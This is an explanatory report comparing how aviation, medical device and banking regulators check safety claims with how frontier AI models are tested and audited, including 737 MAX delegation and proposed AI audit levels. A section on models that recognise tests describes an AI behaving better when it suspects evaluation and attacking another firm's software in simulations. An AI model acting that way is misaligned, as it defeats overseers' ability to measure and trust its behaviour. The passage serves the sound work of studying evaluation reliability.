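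Before training, the engineers choose the type of network and state what performance they will accept. They then train it, check it on the validation set and repeat until it meets that standard. Next, they run the test set and try to make the network fail using sensor noise, fog, pictures from outside its domain and pictures designed to cause errors. They also vary the training data slightly to see whether training still produces a similar network. If the network fails and they improve the data, they may need a new test set, because they have learned from the old one.

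Finally, the engineers convert the trained network to run on the aircraft's own computer. That computer may have much less memory, so they may have to round the weights or remove parts of the network. They must then show that these changes have not damaged the network's performance. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that this check must be done in the assembled system or software, because tests of separate components cannot show whether the installed network still matches the trained one.

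#### The promise about unseen data

EASA also wants developers to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse the network could do in service than it did in development. One classical bound is:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the type of network, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Suppose d is 1 million, N is 10 million and δ is 5%. The gap is then 55 percentage points, so a network that was wrong on 1% of its training pictures might be wrong on 56% of new ones. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 124 billion training pictures.

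EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks. In the meantime, it suggests using a large separate test set, since a bound from testing need not depend on the network's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,400 independent test pictures are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Testing on that many pictures is feasible, but one percentage point is a very large margin for a system whose failure could destroy an aircraft. Consistent with this, EASA will not at first accept AI components at software levels A or B, the two most critical, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

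Learning assurance is more convincing as a way to find mistakes than as proof of a low failure rate. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applied such a process to a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data. This produced a more detailed definition of the operating conditions than others had produced for the same use. A reviewer needs that definition to check whether the data cover those conditions.

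### ARP6983/ED-324 is still a draft

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It shares many ideas with EASA's paper. If American and European regulators both accept it, manufacturers could follow one process for both, as they do with DO-178C.

The publication date of ARP6983 / ED-324 has slipped. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened a draft for comment on 1 August 2025, and slides for an FAA meeting that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked cases are due in mid-2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels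 C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

EASA's own rules are also unfinished. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and in September *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency had yet to publish its responses.

The FAA has worked from individual applications instead. Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. The FAA and Collins deliberately chose a function at level D, where a mistake would do little harm. Collins submitted test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process. The FAA then agreed in writing on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules for this use.

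According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the draft standard focuses on how developers build a network and pays too little attention to the finished product. It wants measured properties, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. This concern is reasonable because a developer could follow every step and still produce a poor network. But a measured error rate is only as reliable as the data behind it, and the FAA also asks for complete data. Reviewing the development process can reveal faults that the measurements miss, and vice versa.

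### Medical devices: trial results and resemblance

Medical regulators divide the evidence for software into three parts. The manufacturer shows that the output has a recognised connection with the patient's condition and that the software calculates the output correctly. In the third part, clinical validation, the manufacturer shows that using the output achieves its purpose in the intended patients.

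One example is IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. It reports whether a primary care clinic should refer the patient to a specialist, without a doctor having to interpret the image first. The FDA authorised it in 2018 through the route for new devices with no predecessor. The company had enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites and set minimum results beforehand. The program had to detect at least 85% of patients with the disease and clear at least 82.5% of those without it. Among patients with usable results, it detected 173 of the 198 who had the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%).

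The system passed, but the trial included only 198 diseased patients, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 91%. The trial is still stronger evidence than a hospital would usually get from a vendor, because it took place in ordinary clinics and the company couldn't adjust the pass mark after seeing the score.

Later products can use the 510(k) route if they have the same intended use as an older device. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the older one. In 2020 the FDA cleared EyeArt, a competing program for diabetic eye disease, with IDx-DR as the older device. EyeArt's maker had also run its own trial, so a device cleared through 510(k) may still have been tested clinically.

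The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 in the summer of 2025, and about 97% of them came through the 510(k) route. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the public summaries of 903 devices. Just over half reported a clinical performance study, and about a quarter stated that there had been none. Only 12 reported a randomised trial. The evidence may be somewhat better than these figures suggest, because a summary can leave out work that the FDA saw, but a hospital deciding what to buy has only the summary.

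Similarity to an existing device is weaker evidence of safety for AI than for machinery. Two infusion pumps with the same motor and valve tend to fail in the same ways. If two neural networks have the same purpose and design but different training data, one may miss a disease in patients whom the other diagnoses correctly. Comparing a new AI device with an existing one therefore depends almost entirely on test data, which need to include the kinds of patients who will use the device.

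### Bank models: predictions against outcomes

A bank's validators begin with conceptual soundness, which is whether the model makes sense in theory. For a mortgage model, they ask why the developers chose each variable and whether data from years of low interest rates still apply. They might raise the unemployment figure and check that predicted defaults rise too. If predicted defaults fell, something would be wrong, even if the model had closely matched past results.

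They then compare predictions with results, which bankers call outcomes analysis. Back-testing does this with data from a period the developers did not use to build the model. The best-known back-test comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for bank capital. It checks estimates of value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days.

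The test covers 250 trading days, about a year, at 99% confidence. A day when the loss exceeds the prediction is an exception. An accurate model should have about 2.5 exceptions over that period, and the bank's actual count places it in a green, yellow or red zone. The multiplier in the table helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. The probabilities assume that exceptions on different days are independent.

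| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if exceptions are twice as common as predicted | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89% | 44% | 1.5 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 11% | 53% | 1.7 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | About 1 in 4,000 | 3% | 2 |

In the yellow zone, the bank can try to show that bad luck or an unusual market caused the exceptions. In the red zone, supervisors presume the model is faulty.

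The table also shows that, after a year of data, a model that understates risk badly enough to double the exceptions still has a 44% chance of a green result. The Basel Committee accepted this because a stricter cut-off would penalise more banks with accurate models. The test also counts exceptions without measuring their size, so a bank that lost ten times the predicted amount on one day could still get a green result.

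Even so, few AI evaluations provide evidence as good as the bank's. The bank records a prediction every morning and can check it against the market by evening, and a poor record costs it money. A hospital could do something similar with the triage tool by checking each month how many patients ranked as non-urgent turned out to need urgent care. Nobody can back-test a prediction that a model will not help someone build a biological weapon, because there is no regular supply of outcomes to check it against.

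### What AI developers test

Frontier developers test for dangerous abilities before anyone has used them to cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common methods, which differ a lot in cost.

A relative assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe enough. If the new model consistently does worse than the old one on biology tests, the developer may not need to assess it further. This is quick, but it relies on the earlier judgement being right, and general tests can miss an improvement in one narrow skill.

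A bottleneck assessment focuses on a step that experts believe stops most attackers. For a biological weapon, this could be practical laboratory skill, which is hard to learn from a textbook. If the model can't help a beginner past that step, the developer concludes that the risk is low. That conclusion doesn't hold if the experts picked the wrong step or attackers find a way around it.

In a threat simulation, people attempt a large part of a harmful task in a safe imitation of it, some with the model and some without, and the developer compares their success rates. This comes closest to measuring how much the model would help someone cause harm, but it is slow and expensive, and often has too few participants. Suppose 5 of 50 beginners succeed without the model and 10 of 50 succeed with it. The success rate has doubled, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about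 4 percentage points lower with the model to 24 points higher. The developer could truthfully report that it found no statistically significant effect. Before treating that result as reassuring, a reviewer should ask how large an effect the study could have detected.

The Forum lists other ways a test can mislead. A model may refuse a question it could have answered, so testers must distinguish refusal from inability. It may have seen the test questions in training. Testers may also stop before finding the instructions or tools that bring out its best performance. Refusals and stopping too early make a model look safer than it is, which matters because the developer running the test usually hopes for a low score.

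### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument is needed because test results alone do not show why a product is safe enough. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, following a fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people.

A developer might claim that selling access to a model will not unacceptably raise the risk of attacks on hospital networks. If tests show that the model can carry out such attacks, the argument has to rest on safeguards. The developer could argue that filters block almost all harmful requests, that staff will notice and ban customers who get past the filters, and that thieves can't steal the weights. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of red teaming. A reviewer can then look for the weakest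 point, such as a red team that had only two weeks to test safeguards that criminals will have months to attack.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from causing one, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first argument is the easiest to support with capability tests, but it becomes unavailable as models improve.

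The main weakness of a safety case is that its writers want a particular answer. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the safety case was full of errors and that its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the type had flown for decades. A well-written safety case for an AI model could have the same fault. A safety case is more useful if its writers must also describe what evidence would have changed their minds.

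### How much a clean test record proves

Developers often support a safety argument by reporting that a system passed every test. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of tests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, that chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small

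Showing through testing that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. No manufacturer can test for that long, which is another reason why standards set a level of rigour for aircraft software instead of a failure rate.

Suppose an AI developer tries 3,000 harmful prompts and the model refuses them all. The failure rate for prompts of that kind is then below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If customers send a million such prompts a day, this result is still compatible with almost 1,000 harmful answers daily. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 630. The same arithmetic applies to banks. A year of 250 trading days without an exception would show only that the true rate was below about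 1.2%, which isn't enough to confirm that a 99% model stays within its 1% limit.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 prompts are 100 ideas, each worded in 30 ways, the evidence may be closer to 100 trials, and the limit closer to 3%. Attackers are a bigger problem because they don't choose prompts at random, and once one finds a prompt that works, thousands of others can copy it.

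Most published AI safety benchmarks can rank two models but can't show whether either meets a limit on risk, because they don't report how uncertain their results are or how severe the failures would be. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass and fail rates, typically without confidence intervals. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

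For each kind of harmful request, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying how often a model fails to refuse by how often people make the request. In their test of Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, it refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. Requests for sexual content were also far more common in real conversations. Multiplying their inputs gives one failure in about 90,000 conversations for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (Their table prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match their formula.) The method estimates how often failures happen but not how severe they are, and one bad answer about self-harm may matter more than hundreds of explicit stories.

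### A proposal for statistical certificates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes replacing loose claims about testing with a certificate that a system can fail to earn. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions it covers. The developer then measures the system against that limit, without needing access to its internal workings.

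One example is a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The tester takes a picture in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian and makes many slightly altered copies, with glare, scratches on the lens or electronic noise. For each copy, the tester records the system's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the tester can estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for error.

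Separating the two stages is the best part of the proposal because it would stop a developer from choosing the limit after seeing the result. Neither NIST's framework nor most company frameworks prevent this. Anyone with access to the system could repeat the test. On networks of about 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates came within 1% of the right answer in less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

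However, the proposal cannot support the limit Levy and Perl choose, which is one failure in a billion hours. They say a developer can calculate the required sample size with Hoeffding's inequality but don't give the number. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, which would take a computer checking a million pictures a second some 73,000 years. The limit is also per hour, while the test measures failures per picture, and a camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour. The braking example contains no measurements, so it doesn't show that any real system could pass.

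The tester starts only with pictures that the system already recognises correctly, so a system that missed 2% of pedestrians in perfect conditions could still get an excellent score on the rest. The estimate also depends on the scores following a bell curve far into the tail, where the sample contains little or no data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that language models' scores on text with added typing errors often fail the test for normality. The estimates remained accurate in one comparison, but they have no formal guarantee unless the scores are normally distributed. The certificate also does not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the agreed range.

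A less ambitious margin of 1 in 1,000 looks practical, because automated tests could handle the roughly 2.3 million pictures it would need. An authority could use such a certificate for image software in factories or clinics, alongside an ordinary accuracy test on unaltered pictures. The certificate could not replace the other evidence in a safety case.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these methods assume that a product behaves in use as it did in the test. Volkswagen broke that assumption by programming diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less until they were over, a fraud that US authorities exposed in 2015. An AI model may learn to recognise a test without being programmed to.

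In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum expected that developers might increasingly have to consider model abilities that undermine risk assessments. Suppose testers give several models a task in a simulated network, where the quickest way to finish is to attack another firm's software. Suppose also that the newer models attack less often than the older ones, but their outputs state more often that they are being tested.

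The lower attack rate may mean that the newer models are safer, or that they behave better when they treat a situation as a test. If a newer model makes no attack in 300 runs, the 3/p rule puts its attack rate below 1%. But if its output identified the situation as a test in 260 of those runs, only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves otherwise, and 40 runs without an attack only put the rate below about 7%. Even that limit may be too low, since a model can treat a scenario as a test without its output showing it.

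Telling the model that its target is real would not settle the question, because the model might not believe it. Testers can build more realistic scenarios and report separately the runs in which a model mentioned a test. If they publish only one attack rate for all runs, a reviewer can't tell how much of the good behaviour depended on the model recognising the test.

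## Who checks the assessment

Nearly all the evidence that an aircraft, a medical device or an AI model is safe comes from the company that wants to sell it. Few outsiders can repeat a flight test or a clinical trial, so they rely on someone to check the company's work. The value of that check depends on the checker's skill and independence. Independence here covers who pays the checker, what they may see, and whether they can keep the product off the market.

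A house buyer faces the same problem. A surveyor paid by the seller has a reason to play down the damp. The buyer can hire their own surveyor, but that won't help much if the seller keeps the cellar locked, and even a thorough survey is useless once the buyer has signed.

### Delegation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every design, so for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the checking to qualified people who work for the manufacturer. Authorities in other countries do the same. In other respects the FAA looks very independent. It runs on public money, it can demand the documents and tests it needs, and no new airliner carries passengers without its certificate.

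Under the US system in place since 2005, the FAA authorises a unit inside the manufacturer. The unit's members act for the FAA, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. The House Transportation Committee's report *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites FAA data showing that four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

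The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep new or critical designs for its own engineers. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft. According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the delegated work included the plans that covered MCAS, new flight control software.

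MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the aircraft's nose down when that sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the condition "catastrophic", but Boeing withheld this from the FAA. Business Jet Traveler reports that in 2016 a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company, including that MCAS might activate repeatedly. The employee did not tell the FAA, and no rule required them to. In a Boeing survey that November, 39% of employees with this authority said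 they had experienced "undue pressure".

Democratic staff wrote the House report, but the Department of Transportation's inspector general also concluded in 2021 that Boeing's structure did not make these employees adequately independent. The inspector general also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, although both had followed the established process. Keeping more of the work at the FAA might not have been enough, because its engineers could have demanded the simulator result only if they had known it existed.

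Congress changed the law in December 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains that companies may no longer interfere with employees who act for the FAA, for example by putting undue pressure on them or giving them work unrelated to certification. The FAA must now approve the engineers a manufacturer picks for this role, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs. The FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* adds that an expert panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, and that the agency agreed with them all. The inspector general still lists two of its own 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on changes to existing designs so that it deals properly with new technology.

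The FAA also took back the job of issuing the certificate that each finished aircraft needs before delivery. It did this for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, FAA officials asked their superiors in August 2023 to let Boeing resume the work. Five months later, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight.

From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued these certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) found that production quality was comparable whoever issued them, and returned the job to Boeing in July 2026. Alternating weeks is a good way to test a delegate because it allows a direct comparison, although Boeing knew about the comparison. The method would not work for design approval, because a manufacturer designs each aircraft model only once.

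### Medical reviewers and notified bodies

A device maker pays the FDA to review its application, and the fee for a standard premarket approval exceeds half a million dollars. The maker owes the fee whatever the result and cannot take the application to a rival agency, so the payment gives it little influence over the decision. The reviewers are public employees who can see confidential data, ask for more and keep the device off the market. But they seldom repeat the maker's tests, so they depend on the maker to report its data honestly.

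In the European Union, the maker of a medical device chooses who assesses it. Most devices above the lowest risk class need a certificate from a notified body, usually a private firm that a national authority has designated to assess products against EU law. A triage tool like the hospital group's would normally need this certificate. The notified body audits the maker's quality system and examines the device's technical documents. It can refuse, suspend or withdraw the certificate, and national authorities can order a dangerous product off the market.

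A maker that chooses and pays its own checker may look for a lenient one. EU law therefore bars makers from applying to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. Makers must also disclose earlier applications that they withdrew or that another body refused. The authorities supervise the notified bodies and can end a body's designation.

These bodies can still miss deliberate fraud. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company PIP had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had audited PIP for years, but it announced its visits and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. EU law now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

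### Effective challenge inside a bank

The "effective challenge" that US regulators want for bank models usually comes from the bank's own employees. They can see how colleagues built a model and can talk to the people who use it. But the bank that pays them might also profit from a favourable model.

In January 2012, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new model for estimating the risk of a trading portfolio in London. The model cut the estimated risk by about half, and a spreadsheet behind it contained an error that understated market volatility. The portfolio later lost about $6 billion. The bank's own investigation found some evidence that the reviewers had rushed under pressure and been more willing to overlook flaws.

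SR 26-2, the guidance US regulators issued in April 2026, warns of conflicts of interest between the people who develop models and those who validate them. The Federal Reserve also says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, whatever the organisational structure. A separate department can indeed do careless work. But outsiders can see rigour less easily than structure, so a bank with weak separation can easily claim that its reviews are rigorous.

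Internal audit usually examines whether the bank's validation is effective and whether people follow its policies, but does not validate the mortgage model again. If the validators had approved 40 models in a row without requesting a change, an internal auditor should ask why.

Models bought from a vendor are harder to challenge because the vendor may keep its code, data or methods secret. The regulators still want banks to understand a vendor's model, have someone validate it and compare its predictions with actual results. A large bank can refuse to buy a model unless the vendor provides the information it needs, as the hospital group could when buying its triage tool.

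Government examiners check the bank from outside and can read its internal records, question its staff and require changes. Their power over models is limited, however, because SR 26-2 "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements". Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, but a footnote preserves their power to act on violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices".

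An examiner has no grounds to criticize a bank solely because it has never validated its mortgage model. But if the bank uses the model to decide how much money to set aside for losses, and cannot tell whether the amount is anywhere near enough, the examiner could treat that as an unsafe practice.

SR 26-2 replaced the guidance that examiners had used since 2011, and the OCC withdrew its handbook on model risk at the same time. SR 26-2 did not remove a legal duty, because the regulators had stated in their own rules since 2021 that guidance is not binding. Banks can now spend less effort on models that hardly matter, but examiners may have to wait until a weakness is serious enough to count as unsafe.

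### Self-assessment and outside tests of AI

AI developers mostly assess their own models. Their employees can see almost everything, and their executives can stop a release, which no outside tester can do. But the same executives want to launch the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a deadline.

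Developers also invite outsiders to test their models. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Those with deeper access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence what they tested, when, and what they published. Some companies did not name the evaluators they had used. Most assessments covered a model at one point in time, and the company might change it a week later.

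An evaluator who publishes an unwelcome result may not be invited back. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators may also have a conflict of interest if they take payment from the developers they evaluate or sell them other services. The AI Evaluator Forum has proposed minimum conditions that cover access, payments that depend on the result, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict.

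Some outside reviews have gone further than testing a model. METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, which let an outsider question the company's reasoning as well as its test scores. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems. A rival has the skill and a motive to find faults, but it may hold back because its own models are assessed in return.

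Government institutes do not depend on developers for money. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. In some tests, they could also see internal documents or the model's written reasoning. But they rely on developers for this access, and neither can block a model's release the way the FAA can block a new aircraft.

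### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A company can also hire an outside body to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. ISO publishes the standard but does not issue certificates. The certifier first reviews the company's documents and readiness, then interviews people and examines a sample of records to check that staff follow its AI management system. The company must correct any serious failures. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly audits in between.

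ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. It adds to a general standard that bars certifiers of management systems from certifying a system they helped to design. A national accreditation body can check that a certifier meets these requirements. Accreditation is not always compulsory, so a buyer should ask whether the certifier is accredited to certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

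The certificate records the auditors' finding, based on the evidence they sampled, that the organisation's management system met the standard's requirements within a stated scope. If a triage vendor holds one, the hospital group can reasonably expect the vendor to have a process for assessing risks, people responsible for it and records of its decisions.

The certificate does not show that the triage tool is safe, accurate, fair or legal. The auditors need not have tested it on any patient records. The vendor sets its own risk criteria, so a certified company could sell a tool that misses 60 urgent patients in 1,000 if it had properly recorded and accepted that risk. The certificate also covers only its stated scope, which might be one office or product line, so the hospital group should read the scope statement before relying on the certificate.

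The main kinds of checker compare as follows.

| Checker | Who pays | What the checker may see | Power over the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA engineers | The public | What they request or the manufacturer discloses | Can refuse approval |
| Manufacturer's staff acting for the FAA | The manufacturer | Most internal information | Can withhold a finding that the design complies |
| FDA reviewers | The public and device makers, through set fees | The application, further data on request, and factories | Can keep it off the market |
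| EU notified body | The maker that chose it | Technical documents, quality system and factory | Can refuse or withdraw the certificate needed for sale |
| Bank's validators | The bank | In-house models in full, bought models in part | Can press for changes, if they have enough standing |
| Bank examiners | Mostly banks, through compulsory fees | Internal records and staff | Can act on illegal or unsafe practices |
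| Invited AI tester | Often the developer | Usually little more than a customer sees | None |
| Government AI institute | The public | What the developer agrees to share | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | The organisation that chose it | Records and staff within the scope | Can refuse a certificate, but cannot stop the product |

### A proposal for auditing frontier developers

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a more demanding check for companies that build frontier models. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims, and would compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The proposal covers developers that keep their model weights private but not companies that only use someone else's model, so the hospital group would still have to assess its own use.

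The audit would examine the whole company because a favourable result for one model can be correct but misleading. The company may use a riskier version internally, or may loosen a filter the day after the audit. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still help if another program breaks the request into harmless-looking steps. Good safeguards on the public product achieve little if a thief can copy the model's weights from a poorly protected server.

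Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence an audit can justify. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system through an interface, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
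| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the system's inner workings, safety cases, incident records and interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models, training data, relevant staff and decisions | Deception that also defeats the monitoring equipment |
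| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. They might report that in three weeks of testing they found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they would repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. AAL-4 audits would draw on the verification of arms control treaties and would have to convince someone who expects the company to cheat.

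Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the lowest of their four levels, for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 soon for those closest to the state of the art. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report among the first audits at AAL-1, the highest level that existing practice had reached. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026, and thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027 if heavy investment began at once. An audit would expire when its assumptions stopped holding, for example after a major change to the model.

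### Objections to frontier audits

Auditors with deep access could leak a company's secrets. Thieves could also target them to steal the model's weights, in which case the audit would have caused the harm it was meant to prevent. Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors can work on company premises or on monitored devices, and that access can be split among several auditors. Companies already share secrets this way during mergers. Software can also let auditors run tests without seeing the weights, though Anthropic and the UK institute had tried one such system only on small models not in commercial use.

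This reply is convincing for the lower levels, which do not require auditors to hold the weights, but weaker for AAL-3, which requires full access for years. Security is therefore a good reason to delay the highest levels, but not to refuse an AAL-1 audit.

There are also too few qualified auditors. One audit may need experts in AI, computer security, biology and corporate governance, and many people who understand frontier models work for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest teams from several organisations, a formal accreditation scheme and extra training for academic researchers. Recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical work but not lead the audit. These steps would help, but training takes time, and strict rules on independence make the shortage worse at first. The FAA faced a similar choice between independence and expertise when it relied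 on Boeing's engineers, who knew the aircraft.

Auditors may also come to depend on their clients. Financial auditors approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company, before its fraud came to light in 2001. The proposal would ban payments that depend on the result, separate auditing from consulting, and require auditors to disclose their financial ties. A non-profit oversight body, following government-approved standards, would inspect the auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation. The proposal models this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies.

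Some professions treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An AI auditor would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a specialist firm could hardly meet either limit without other work. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and suggest the limit may have to be higher. For AAL-3, they want someone other than the audited company to pay. A compulsory levy could fund this if a public body assigned the auditors, but someone with legal authority would have to impose the levy.

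Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors over government ones because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models, but they want public authorities to set the rules and supervise. Under this arrangement, a company could still release a model after an auditor published a damning report. Customers, insurers or government buyers might then reject it, and a legislature could attach legal consequences to the audit's result. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

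Even a well-paid auditor with complete access needs a standard to audit against. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulation sets few substantive safety standards for frontier developers and mostly requires them to have their own policies. An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, but has very little to check if the company promised only to keep risk "acceptable".

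## Changes, monitoring and incident reports after release

Auditors and regulators examine a product at one point in time, but an airliner may then fly for 30 years, and an AI developer may replace its model within weeks. Aviation, medicine and banking each have ways to decide which changes need a new check and to report failures to someone who can act on them.

### Aircraft: design changes, directives and compulsory reports

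Under US rules, a change to a certified aircraft design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. The FAA has a simple procedure for approving minor changes. Every other change is major, and the manufacturer must submit data showing that the altered design still complies. If a change is so extensive that nearly the whole design must be investigated again, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate.

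If engineers raise a landing gear warning's trigger height from 500 to 700 feet, they can use their traceability records to find the code and tests that depend on that height. They can then rerun those tests, check for side effects and keep much of the old evidence. But retraining a neural network can change every weight at once, so the developer has to repeat most of the evaluation.

The FAA can respond to faults that emerge in service by issuing an airworthiness directive, which may require anything from adding a page to the flight manual to grounding a fleet. Nine days after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, it ordered operators to add a procedure for pilots to follow if a false sensor reading pushed the nose down. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a proper fix. The agency still judged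 that the new procedure would be enough for the time being and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, but a second crash followed in March 2019.

Regulators learn about many faults from compulsory reports. In US aviation, a manufacturer has 24 hours to report certain failures and defects after establishing that they occurred, and an airline has about four days to report those on a similar list. In the European Union, aviation organisations must report listed safety occurrences within 72 hours of learning about them. If they find a real or potential risk, they then have 30 days to send a preliminary analysis and normally three months to finish it. Because the first deadline is short, regulators receive a warning before anyone knows the cause.

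### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

A list of reportable events can miss a misunderstanding that caused no harm. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

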